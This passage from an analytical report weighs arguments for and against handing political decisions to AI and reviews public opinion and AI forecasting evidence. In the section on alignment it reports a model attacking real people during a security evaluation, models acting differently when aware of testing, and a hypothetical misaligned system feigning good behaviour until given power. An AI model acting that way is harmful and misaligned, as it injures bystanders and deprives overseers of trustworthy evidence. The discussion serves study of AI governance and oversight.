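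Somebody also has to apply the conditions. Adelstein expects that even a gradual handoff will require some deliberate steps, such as giving AI systems control of the legal system, and people could stop at those points to check whether the conditions are met. But a council that approves AI advice without scrutiny would never reach such a point.

### Whether AI would find moral answers

The argument doesn't strictly require moral questions to have correct answers. Adelstein wants AI to find and follow those answers if they exist, and otherwise to work out a compromise among the views people would reach after careful reflection.

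He imagines a parliament of moral theories. Suppose that, after reflection, 50% of people would judge a population by its total welfare, so that enough modestly happy lives could outweigh a few very happy ones. Another 30% would see no moral reason to create extra happy people, and the remaining 20% would count an extra life as good only if its welfare exceeded some threshold. The AI would then decide as if these groups held parliamentary seats in those proportions.

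The result depends on the parliament's rules as well as how its seats are divided. Under majority voting, the largest group needs only one defector to get everything it wants. If each group controls resources in proportion to its seats, the two smaller groups together keep half of them. Choosing between these rules is itself a moral question. A commenter on Forethought's website raised the more basic problem that nobody has good data on what people value. The commenter had voted for Brexit, was tired of hearing wrong explanations of why, and doubted that even a superintelligent AI could infer the true reasons from the vote.

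In a follow-up, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Adelstein, again writing as Bentham's Bulldog, gives odds of about 60% that people could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. He thinks even a system that failed would probably come closer to those answers than people do. He ranks current models below doctoral students in philosophy and above most undergraduates.

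In one of Adelstein's plans, human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions, and developers use the grades to train a better system. That system then grades the next one, and so on. This works only if each grader can recognise philosophy better than its own. If each of ten rounds had a 90% chance (an invented figure) of rewarding sound reasoning over reasoning that merely sounded good, all ten would succeed only about 35% of the time. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for Forethought's podcast, doubted that repeated self-evaluation would work as well as the plan needs it to.

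Adelstein sees more promise in a plan he credits to Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuition. They would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics and forecasting, and then ask the best one about ethics. But a method that works well for predicting elections may not work especially well for judging right and wrong. Adelstein concedes that careful reasoning might only make a system's beliefs more consistent, so a system that started with the wrong moral intuitions could stay wrong.

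### Alignment, character and control

Adelstein agrees that giving power to a misaligned AI would be extremely bad, and says people should wait until they are sure it is aligned, unless the alternative is worse. He expects them to find out whether it is aligned fairly soon after building advanced AI, partly because techniques for understanding models are improving. He jokes that in 500 years people will either know they have solved alignment or be dead. Survival would be weaker evidence of alignment than this suggests, because a misaligned system could behave well until somebody gave it power.

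Making alignment a condition keeps the argument consistent but makes it less useful as a guide to present policy. Adelstein thinks his argument gives people some reason to be wary of efforts to make it harder for AI to make government decisions. But if nobody knows whether any system will meet the argument's conditions, such barriers may give people time to check.

People might also struggle to tell whether an AI had discovered moral truths they don't yet accept or was misaligned, because its recommendations would look wrong to them in either case. Adelstein proposes first establishing that the system is good at philosophy, then asking it whether its conclusions are objectively right. But a misaligned system that was good at philosophy could pass that test and then lie about its conclusions.

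Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good character, because awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2 transcripts in Anthropic's own audit (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

The behaviour of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, is a reason to doubt that AI is already more virtuous than people. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, it tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often attacked even where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. A model can evidently answer a moral question correctly and then act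 against its answer, the same failing Adelstein sees in people who believe eating meat is wrong but still eat it.

Even if a system were virtuous, who controls it would still be a problem. Adelstein suggests that an international project could build the systems, or that governments could act only on plans that the leading models from several companies all support, with outside investigators checking for collusion. A reader on Forethought's website objected that states and companies can rewrite an AI system's whole character. Adelstein replied that a system under their control presumably wouldn't be virtuous. The reader answered that a company could build a virtuous system, wait for the handoff and then seize control of the system. The six conditions don't rule this out, because they all concern the system and not the people who can change it.

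### A technocracy in which people choose the goals

Henrik Skaug Sætra makes a more limited proposal in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (2020). People would choose society's basic values and goals, and AI would have the authority to find and carry out the policies that best achieve them. His argument has three premises: a society should judge policies by its own fundamental values, it should adopt the policies that do best by that standard, and AI is better than people at finding and carrying out such policies in certain complex areas. He doesn't claim that the third premise is true yet, and says that readers can treat the paper as void until it is.

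To set the technical questions aside, Sætra imagines a society that finds a "magical decision box", which produces policies when people give it goals and constraints. In rigorous tests it has clearly beaten human experts and made no major errors, but nobody can work out how it reasons. He asks whether the society should use it, and considers five political objections.

Two objections to giving AI major decisions concern political participation. Aristotle thought that people fulfil their nature by taking part in politics, and many political theorists think a government has no legitimacy without public participation. Sætra replies that few citizens help make policy today, and that more of them could join a debate about basic values than one about the details of a tax code. He cites WeBuildAI, a project in which people helped design an algorithm for transporting donated food. The service became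 more efficient, and people thought its results were fairer.

A third objection is that machines cannot be moral, so they should not make decisions that affect people's wellbeing. Sætra answers that this rule would also forbid self-driving cars and even automatic braking. Another worry is that nobody could understand the system's reasoning. He argues that people could judge it by its results, as politicians already do with economists whose methods they can't follow. He would make a human council, or the system's producers, accountable for its decisions. He also insists that people monitor the system and be able to step in, noting that the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted many systems that had learned from normal behaviour.

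Judging by results is harder in government than with the box, because results may arrive late and have many causes, as in the UK's probation reform. People also can't easily separate goals from policies. A city that tells an AI system to reduce homelessness hasn't said how to weigh rough sleeping against evictions. People must either settle thousands of such trade-offs themselves or leave them to the system. Sætra accepts that technical questions are also political, which is partly why he wants the public involved in designing the algorithms. WeBuildAI shows that this can work for one local service, but a national budget involves far more trade-offs.

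Adelstein would find this arrangement too cautious, because it would carry out a society's moral mistakes more efficiently. If voters gave no weight to wild animals, the system wouldn't either. In a later interview, Pondering AI's *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, Sætra said that societies always have some technocracy and some democracy, but "should be wary of trying to go all out".

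### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of several large AI companies argued publicly about handing control to AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that people should not be content with a "handover" of society to AI. Earlier that month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that curing cancer in exchange for all control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

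On 25 November the news site Axios linked the two men's remarks to a view inside Anthropic, though neither man had named the company. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited people familiar with internal discussions who described a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills did not say how many. Dean Ball of OpenAI told her that the view was extremely common among people concerned with AI safety, though not all of them thought it was good.

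People can expect a handoff without wanting one. Nash reports in *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to ‘Surrender Human Free Will’* that Wang opposes a handoff but found it "hard to imagine" that humanity would keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. Adelstein also thinks that people will probably lose control of most major decisions in the long run, and so wants them to choose carefully which AI systems take over.

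Mills also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February 2026, Amodei said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people, perhaps using criteria derived from human values. But he also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

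Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he compared government by AI to autocracy and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He thinks AI could help citizens make informed decisions and find common ground, according to Business Today's *Should humans hand over decisions to AI?*. An Anthropic spokesperson had told Axios that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report. Amodei's denial described his own position, so it doesn't settle what some of his employees believe.

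His main defence was that AI performing a task is different from AI governing. One way to tell them apart is to ask who sets the aim. When AI drives a car or designs a cancer drug, a person has chosen the aim and can stop the work, whereas an AI that governs chooses aims for other people or makes rules that bind them. Braking to avoid a pedestrian is a task, even though a life depends on it, while deciding which patients should receive a scarce treatment is governing. The economy in Amodei's 2024 essay would also involve AI governing, unless people set the criteria and could change them.

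Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. He said all the companies are automating increasingly complex work. Some of that work could affect who governs. For example, an AI system that built the next model without supervision could shape the values of every later AI adviser. According to The Straits Times, Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. Amodei said the company doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive leading models fully autonomously, but he did not say where the limit should be.

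## The case that political decisions must stay with people

Adelstein's case for a handoff relies on the premise that the quality of a decision matters more than who makes it. Many political philosophers reject this because they think a government needs legitimacy, meaning the right to decide for others, and that good decisions alone don't give it that right. If they are right, an AI system could meet all six of Adelstein's conditions and still have no right to set taxes. Some of their arguments apply only to AI that makes decisions, while others also count against AI that recommends them.

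### Knowing better and having the right to rule

The best-known version of the objection is in the philosopher David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2007). Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at telling which, but he denies that this gives those people authority, the moral power to require others to act. He calls the mistaken inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know exactly which operation a patient needs, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens never consented to their government, so its authority needs another basis.

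Estlund's own argument has two premises: authority needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and the claim that a particular group knows best will not meet that standard. Suppose, for example, that one religion is true and its followers therefore know best how to run the state. Citizens who doubt it are mistaken, but it still seems wrong to coerce them on the basis of a doctrine they don't believe. Some objections don't count, such as those of people who think their own race should rule the others.

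Estlund still cares about the quality of decisions. If only fairness mattered, a country could replace elections with coin tosses, which treat citizens equally because none of them can affect the result. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer who thinks the jury made a mistake must still keep the prisoner locked up, but only because trials tend to find the truth. Similarly, democratic laws bind people because democracy makes better decisions than chance would, and better ones than any other procedure that all reasonable views could accept. A government of experts might make even better decisions but would still lack authority.

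An AI system that forecasts better than any minister has shown only that it is correct. Adelstein doesn't simply commit the fallacy, because he also argues that the enormous stakes are a reason to let the system rule. But reasonable people can doubt that the stakes are what he thinks, or that the system is as wise as its tests suggest, and for Estlund such doubt is enough to defeat the justification. His standard may be too strict, since reasonable people can also doubt that elections produce good decisions. The standard also doesn't rule out AI authority permanently. If an AI system's superiority became as hard to doubt as a calculator's, a justification based on it might meet the standard, though this is difficult to imagine for moral questions.

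Estlund's argument doesn't apply to AI advisers, because an adviser claims no authority. A minister's right to decide is the same whether the advice comes from a civil servant, a book or a language model.

### Decisions that people cannot follow

The legal philosopher John Danaher built a different argument on Estlund's model. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he reasons as follows:

1. A legitimate way of making public decisions must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
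2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for people to do either.
3. Reliance on algorithms therefore threatens legitimacy.

Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses. An algorithm assigns each item to any shelf with space, so unrelated products sit side by side. Workers know what the system is for and that it saves money, but they need its directions to find anything. Danaher fears that governments could end up in the same position by adopting one useful tool after another.

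He thinks citizens must be able to examine and criticise the factors behind a decision that the state will enforce against them. For that, they need to know more than a system's general purpose, though he doesn't expect them to understand every line of code. This is difficult because companies and agencies keep their systems secret, programmers often can't explain the rules that a system has learned from data, and many systems depend on the output of other systems.

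This argument also applies to advice, as Danaher intended. His definition of algocracy includes systems that only collect and organise the information people use to make decisions. One of his examples is a tax system that recommends action against suspected evaders and lets officials decide whether to follow it. Even Consult, which sorted the public's responses on water regulation, would fit the definition.

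This argument counts more against some uses of an AI adviser than others. If a recommendation on homelessness comes with its evidence and arithmetic, councillors can check the reasoning and defend it in their own words, even if they don't know how the model produced it. They can't do this with a forecast they accept only because the system has been right before, which is how the society in Sætra's thought experiment would treat its magical decision box. The same objection applies to Shulman's proposal, because he expects voters to trust models whose technical details they can't follow.

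Danaher also considered giving each citizen a personal AI assistant, much like Hall's delegates, but doubted that it would help, because most people would depend on somebody else to build it. He also noted that when chess teams paired a person with a computer, top players could be at a disadvantage because they second-guessed the computer too often. A citizen with a very good assistant might likewise do best by obeying it, and would then understand no more than before.

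### Consent, equal control and contestability

Voting is a crude way to learn what people want. An AI system could read millions of written opinions and produce a much more detailed account, so Revel and Pénigaud (2025) ask in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* why such a system shouldn't replace elections. Their example is Multivac, a computer in Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise* that interviews a single voter and then decides who will govern.

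There may be no single public will for an AI system to find. Revel and Pénigaud show this with seven voters and three options, which could be the flats, rent help and shelter beds from the homelessness example. Four voters rank them flats, rent help, beds. Two rank them rent help, beds, flats, and one ranks them beds, rent help, flats. If the option with the most first choices wins, the city builds flats, which four of the seven put first. If each voter instead gives two points to a first choice and one to a second, the flats get 4 × 2 = 8 points and rent help gets 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 9, so rent help wins. Both methods are defensible, and an AI system that reported what the voters "really" wanted would have to favour one of them.

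Revel and Pénigaud then argue from informed consent that political power is legitimate only if people consent to the rules for gaining it, and that they can't consent to rules they don't understand. Anyone can follow a count of ballots, but a language model combines opinions in ways that hardly anyone could interpret. Taken literally, this requirement is too strong because, as Estlund points out, most people never consented to the state they live under. It is more convincing to require only that the rules be plain enough for the losing side to see that it lost.

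They also argue that citizens should share equally in control of the state, and that nobody could verify that a model had given each person's opinion equal weight. Verification is partly a technical problem. One study Revel and Pénigaud propose would give a model deliberately unbalanced sets of opinions and measure whose views its summary favours.

Revel and Pénigaud argue that political decisions must be contestable, meaning that those affected can challenge a decision and have it changed. This requires somebody who can answer for the decision. A language model can produce a plausible justification for almost anything, including the opposite of its previous answer. Judges and officials rationalise too, but Revel and Pénigaud think they differ because they can hold principles as their own and bear responsibility for misapplying them. A government could meet much of this objection by making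 a named person answer for each AI decision, as Albania's prime minister proposes, and by letting people appeal to a human court. But if the court can overturn any decision on its merits, people still have final authority, so the government has not fully handed political decisions over to AI.

All three arguments concern binding decisions. Revel and Pénigaud welcome AI summaries of public opinion as a guide that leaves the choice of policy open. But their worry about blind deference also applies to advice. If everybody regarded a system as superintelligent, nobody would feel qualified to disagree with it, and politicians would lack the confidence to refuse its advice even though they had the right to. Shulman's argument about blame relies on a milder form of this pressure to defer.

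Even AI that only gives advice can undermine equal control over political decisions if only some people control it. In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier on Security, 2025), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders judge political uses of AI by whether they spread or concentrate power. A legislator who uses AI to turn her own principles into a bill becomes less dependent on lobbyists. If party leaders use it to write their instructions into every member's bills, the members lose power, even though they still cast the votes.

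### Autocrats and perfect politicians

Amodei makes the simplest argument. In his November reply to Axios, which NDTV Profit printed in full, he wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better, faster or more decisive decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but says that even if it were true, people should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He concludes that this argument against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI".

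The reply to the promise of efficiency applies to AI as well as to autocrats. But much of the usual case against autocrats concerns what they do with power, such as enriching their families and jailing their rivals. Adelstein's AI would by definition do neither, so Amodei's side needs a separate argument, for example that somebody could seize the system or retrain it. "Never" is also stricter than democratic practice. In wars and epidemics, parliaments give ministers emergency powers and accept less public control in return for speed. Countries can do this without becoming autocracies because the powers are limited and parliament can end them. Amodei's principle is most convincing as a ban on giving up self-government permanently. It isn't an argument against AI advice, which he supports.

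In *The Perfect Politician*, the philosopher Ted Lechterman asks whether three common defences of democracy would still work against an autocrat without vices. He imagines an "algocrat", an AI ruler that has read everything in digital form, from Confucius to restaurant menus, and corrects for the biases in it. It takes account of what citizens want but rules by its own judgement of justice and the common good.

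If democracy is valuable because it gets good results, people would be morally obliged to hand power to an algocrat that reliably got better ones. Other philosophers value democracy because it treats citizens as equals, whereas a king or a ruling class ranks above everyone else. Lechterman thinks the algocrat may escape this objection too, since it isn't a person and would not live among citizens or claim privileges. He may concede too much, because somebody would have to build and maintain the system, and anyone able to alter it would rank above everyone else.

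The strongest argument for keeping political decisions with people is self-determination. People who had no part in making their laws could feel alienated from their society, even if every law served their interests. Lechterman admits that it is unclear how much this matters and that many people might accept alienation in return for much less injustice. The argument still allows AI systems to give advice, because people can adopt a policy as their own after somebody else has thought of it. It would apply to an adviser only if parliament passed whatever the adviser recommended.

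### Central banks, courts and other unelected bodies

The main reply to all these arguments is that results also confer legitimacy, and that democracies already let unelected experts make important decisions. Even opponents of AI rule accept part of this. Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on both procedures and results. A court that mistreated witnesses to get at the truth would be illegitimate, and so would a respectful, open process that clearly led to bad decisions. He therefore doesn't recommend dismantling algorithms, but weighs their benefits, such as catching tax evaders, against the loss of understanding. Estlund wrote in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that legitimate bosses can exist and that the question "What makes you boss?" sometimes has a satisfactory answer.

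A central bank has a fairly good claim to legitimacy. Typically, an elected parliament created it by law and gave it a limited task, such as keeping inflation low. Its governor serves a fixed term and explains the bank's decisions in public, and parliament can change the law. Courts publish their reasons, higher courts can overturn their rulings, and parliament can rewrite most of the laws they apply. Constitutional courts are harder to overrule, which is one reason people argue about their legitimacy.

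Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, analyse such arrangements with principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when a principal gives a task to an agent who often knows more about it. The principal stays in control by monitoring the agent, penalising failure and, if necessary, taking the task back. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, emphasises that the public needs to see rules made in institutions it recognises, reasons it can follow, and impartial review of disputed decisions.

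Parliament could place an AI system under some of the same controls as a central bank governor. It could instruct the system to set interest rates so as to keep inflation near 2%, require it to publish its reasons, and let a committee overrule it. Monitoring would be harder, because the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision. A model also has no career to lose, so the threat of disgrace, which may restrain a governor, would not work on it. The government could retrain or replace the model, provided that the government, rather than a supplier, controlled it.

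Taking the task back from AI may be the hardest part. Wuttke and colleagues warn that a state which replaces its experts with AI may lose the ability to do the work itself, so it could not in practice use its right to end the arrangement. A government could reduce this risk by keeping enough staff to do the job and having them occasionally do it without AI. That would cost money, and the staff would be an obvious target for budget cuts.

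Delegation to experts is therefore a good precedent for giving AI narrow authority that people can withdraw, but a poor one for handing over most major decisions. A parliament that lets a central bank set interest rates still controls taxes, war and the law that governs the bank. If AI decided those matters too, no independent body would have the power to correct it. Danaher adds that today's deference to experts is a compromise, and that AI could widen the gap between the few who understand public decisions and everyone else.

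AI advice fits into existing institutions more easily than AI decision-making does. Schneier on Security gives the example of Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge who has used AI for a second opinion on the ordinary meaning of words in a law. The judge still signs the ruling, and a higher court can still reverse it. But judges may not have to disclose that they consulted AI, and a losing party can't challenge a source it doesn't know about.

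### What citizens say

Surveys and experiments measure perceived legitimacy, or whether people accept a decision-maker's right to decide. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020) reports an early experiment in Germany, in which Starke and Lünich compared reactions to human and AI decision-makers. According to a later review, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), participants saw AI as less legitimate overall. They accepted it more readily when it supported human decision-makers, and consistently saw fully autonomous AI decisions as illegitimate. The experiment predates ChatGPT, so its participants had much less experience of AI than people have now.

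Wuttke and colleagues ran a larger experiment in the UK to find out why people feel they lose control. They recruited participants through the survey company Prolific, matched the sample to the population by age, sex and political affiliation, and analysed answers from 1,198 people. Each participant read three scenarios, about taxes, welfare benefits and bail. Some versions described officials doing the work, and some described AI doing it with clear benefits. Others described AI with the same benefits but added a paragraph on one of three problems: the state would come to depend on AI, people could not properly challenge its decisions, or its workings were opaque.

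When participants read only about the benefits, average trust in government was 3.71, compared with 3.21 for the version with human officials. But their sense of having lost control also rose, by 0.36 points from 4.14 on a scale from 1 to 7. When the text mentioned a problem, trust fell below the level for human officials, and the sense of lost control rose to about 5.4. The share of people who scored above the midpoint for lost control rose from 45.4% with human officials to 81.6% when they read about dependence on AI.

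So people can value what AI does for them and still feel that they have less say. The size of the second effect is harder to interpret because the researchers told participants about AI's flaws but not about those of human offices, which can also be opaque and hard to challenge. The scenarios also concerned administration, and people may react differently when AI chooses the policy itself.

In a more directly political survey, reported in the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019), a quarter of Europeans preferred AI to politicians for policy decisions. Lechterman reports that in the later poll, where 51% of Europeans supported replacing some members of parliament with AI, support was over 75% in China, 40% in the United States and 31% in the UK. The questions differed, so the two surveys don't establish a trend.

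The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, has asked people in many countries whether AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. Nearly 38% agreed in a 2025 round with 1,052 participants, as reported in Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*. In its ninth round, with 1,103 participants from 69 countries, the Collective Intelligence Project found that 36.6% agreed. (Its own annual review, *Democracy and AI*, gives 58% for a similar question about local representatives. Elsewhere the organisation uses 58% for the share who trust chatbots more than their representatives, so the review may have confused the two.)

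Far fewer people want AI to decide. When asked in the ninth round how they would like their community to make decisions, only 3.7% of respondents chose having an AI decide for them, while 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. Only 8.4% wanted another person to decide for them, so the answers don't show much confidence in politicians either. Even assuming that AI decides more accurately than people, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. Many respondents evidently distinguish being right from being in charge, as Estlund does. They are not typical of the world's population, though, since they all had reliable internet access and 67% were under 35.

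National surveys also suggest that people prefer to keep political decisions in human hands. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, in *Democracy by algorithm?*, surveyed 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan. In both countries, support was higher for AI that helps members of parliament than for AI that decides instead of them, and opposition to AI making the decisions was especially strong in the UK. In an American poll from October 2026, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. That question covered AI in general, so it is weaker evidence about political decisions.

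In *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project reports that participants in several 2025 rounds trusted their chatbots but not the companies that make them. This matters for any government that buys an AI adviser from one of those companies.

### Acceptance and the moral question

Public acceptance can't settle whether AI has a right to rule. Many people have accepted kings and dictators, and a population might reject a fair system out of prejudice or habit. Estlund's test concerns what reasonable people could accept, which can differ from what a majority does accept. Acceptance still matters in practice. Abiri argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a legitimacy crisis, because people are more willing to obey rules when they regard the authority behind them as proper.

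Designers can also change how legitimate a decision seems without changing who holds power. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviewer collects people's experiences of a policy issue and a visual display shows these experiences beside predicted support for the policy. In a randomised experiment with 181 people, using the display made decisions seem more legitimate, even though every participant saw decisions that went against their stated preferences. These techniques could help people accept losing a fair vote, but a government could also use them to make an unfair decision easier to accept.

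Part of the moral dispute depends on facts that a trial could establish. A parliament could give an AI system binding authority over one narrow task for two years, with published reasons and a right of appeal, and then take the task back. Observers could check whether people understood the reasons, whether appeals changed decisions, and whether officials could still do the work afterwards. For that task, good results would weaken Danaher's objection and much of what Revel and Pénigaud say about contestability.

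No trial could show how much self-government is worth. People can test their own view by imagining an AI system that governs better than any parliament, explains itself clearly and hears appeals fairly. If they would accept its rule, they object only to the defects of real systems. If they would still refuse, they have to say how much worse a government they would put up with in order to govern themselves. Amodei's "never" implies that no gain in efficiency or security would be large enough, while Lechterman leaves the question open. Most participants in the ninth round also said "never" when asked about the rules everyone lives under, but they were told only that AI was more accurate, not how many lives or how much money its accuracy would save.

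## How well AI systems predict what policies will do

Shulman and Adelstein both expect AI systems to foresee the results of policies better than politicians do, and much of the case for AI advice depends on this. Foreseeing those results takes three abilities: summarising existing evidence, forecasting events, and predicting what a policy would change compared with not adopting it. Researchers have good evidence on how well AI systems forecast events, some on how well they summarise evidence, and very little on how well they predict the effects of policies, which are what a government most needs to know.

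The effect of a policy is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Suppose the council in the homelessness example spends its £10 million on rent help, and two AI advisers both correctly forecast 800 evictions for the following year. One adviser had expected 1,700 evictions without the rent help, which would mean the money prevented 900, while the other had expected 800 either way, which would mean it prevented none. The council can't tell from the result which adviser was right about the policy's effect, because it can't observe the same year without the rent help.

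Governments can estimate a policy's effect by choosing at random where to introduce it. If a lottery decides which of 60 districts get rent help, the districts without it show roughly what would have happened in the others. The difference between the two groups' average outcomes is an estimate of the policy's effect. But most policies start everywhere at once, so there are few measured effects to check an AI system's predictions against.

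### Summarising evidence

The UK government's tests of Consult suggest that software can sort consultation responses about as well as people do. In *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave language models the harder task of finding out what people think about AI and the economy from almost 5.5 million Reddit posts and the transcripts of a chatbot's interviews with 1,058 American adults. The models extracted relevant quotes and grouped them into themes. Two researchers then edited the themes and compared them with 22 that they had found in six reports by organisations such as Gallup and the Pew Research Center. The Reddit posts and the interviews each yielded 16 of the 22 themes.

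That is good enough for a quick first look, and 11 policy researchers who tried an early version of the tool saw it that way. But a summary can only reflect its sources. The interviews didn't cover mental health at work or the fairness of AI hiring tools, probably because the interview guide didn't ask about them. About 26% of the interview quotes concerned the government's role, compared with 1.3% of the Reddit quotes, again because the chatbot had asked about it. Depending on which summary they read, an official could conclude that people care a lot about government action or that they hardly think about it.

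Finding themes is also easier than weighing evidence. A minister who asks whether rent help works needs to know which of several conflicting trials to believe, and the comparison with the six reports didn't test whether AI systems can judge that.

### Forecasting events

Forecasting is easier to test, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) runs FutureEval, a continuous comparison of AI systems and people. Nobody knows the answers when the systems make their predictions, so a model can't recall them from its training data.

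In September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest that no AI had won before. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, hundreds of entrants predicted outcomes such as the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. Those whose predictions stayed closest to the truth for longest earned the most points. Jeffrey Liang, working alone in Texas, built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

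AI forecasts are also cheaper and faster than human ones. A forecast from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the startup FutureSearch uses AI to produce one in ten minutes for a few dollars. For a minister making policy overnight, speed and cost may matter more than a small difference in accuracy.

The people who enter the cup are not necessarily the best in the world. Metaculus therefore also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. It picks the bots by their results on other questions, so that a bot can't join the team through luck on the questions that count. It then combines each team's predictions, usually by taking the median. If the answer to a yes-or-no question turns out to be yes, the bots' score, Metaculus explains, is

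100 × ln(bots' probability of yes ÷ professionals' probability of yes).

If the answer is no, the formula uses the probabilities each group gave to no. Suppose the professionals give an event an 80% chance and the bots give it 60%. If it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.8), or about −28.8. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.2), or about +69.3. When the true chance is 80%, the bots lose 9.2 points on average, because 0.8 × (−28.8) + 0.2 × 69.3 ≈ −9.2. When the true chance is 60%, they gain 10.5 on average. Over many questions, a team does best by giving its honest estimate.

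*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score for each season. The last column of the table converts each score to a probability.

| Season | Bots' average score per question | Bots' probability for an outcome that happened, if professionals gave it 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
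| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The professionals' lead shrank from 20 points to almost nothing in about a year. If the two teams were equally good, there would be more than a 90% chance of a gap at least as large as the summer gap. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so a government that averaged the answers of many mediocre systems would lose much of the benefit.

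A second comparison gave a similar result. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the leading systems had caught up with superforecasters on the institute's own questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, and it admits that it has few comparisons with AI from its client work. But it points out that an AI system that relies on market prices will change its forecasts whenever the market moves, even when the market is overreacting to news. A council that has just designed a new rent-help scheme has no market price to consult, so such a system might do much worse at predicting the scheme's effects.

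The questions in these contests also differ from the ones that governments face. One question in the September cup was whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. A government considering such a restriction would also want to know how it would affect electricity bills. That might take years to become clear, and the cup covers only about four months. Forecasts of events still help governments plan, for instance by estimating how many beds a hospital will need, but they don't show which policy to choose.

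### Predicting the results of experiments

Experiments test more directly whether AI can predict effects, because random assignment lets researchers measure the average effect. The best-known study of this kind, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), by Luke Hewitt and colleagues, covers 70 survey experiments with 476 measured effects and about 105,000 American participants. In a typical survey experiment, researchers show a message to randomly chosen participants and compare their answers with those of participants who didn't read it. Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to simulate how a varied sample of Americans would answer in each group, and used the difference between the simulated groups as the prediction.

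The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Some published results might have been in GPT-4's training data, so the researchers looked separately at studies that were still unpublished and could not have been. The correlation for those studies was 0.90, so memorization doesn't explain the result.

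A high correlation shows that a model can tell strong messages from weak ones, but its estimates may still be far too large or too small. If three messages change opinion by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points and a model predicts 4, 8 and 12, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though every prediction is four times the actual effect. An official could use these predictions to pick the best of the three messages, but not to decide whether any of them is worth its cost.

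Survey experiments also measure what people say soon after reading something, whereas rent help works through landlords, courts and wages over several years. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, conclude from earlier research that models can sometimes predict the effects of experiments better than human forecasters. They add that models predict averages well but are less good at predicting how specific groups, especially marginalised ones, behave in specific circumstances. Many social policies, including housing for long-term rough sleepers, are aimed at such groups. GPT-4 is now several generations old and current models may do better, but a higher score on survey experiments would not show whether they can predict how policies affect these groups over several years.

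### Tests of AI advice

Five recent studies tested something closer to policy advice. None of them compared a recommendation with what happened when a real government followed it.

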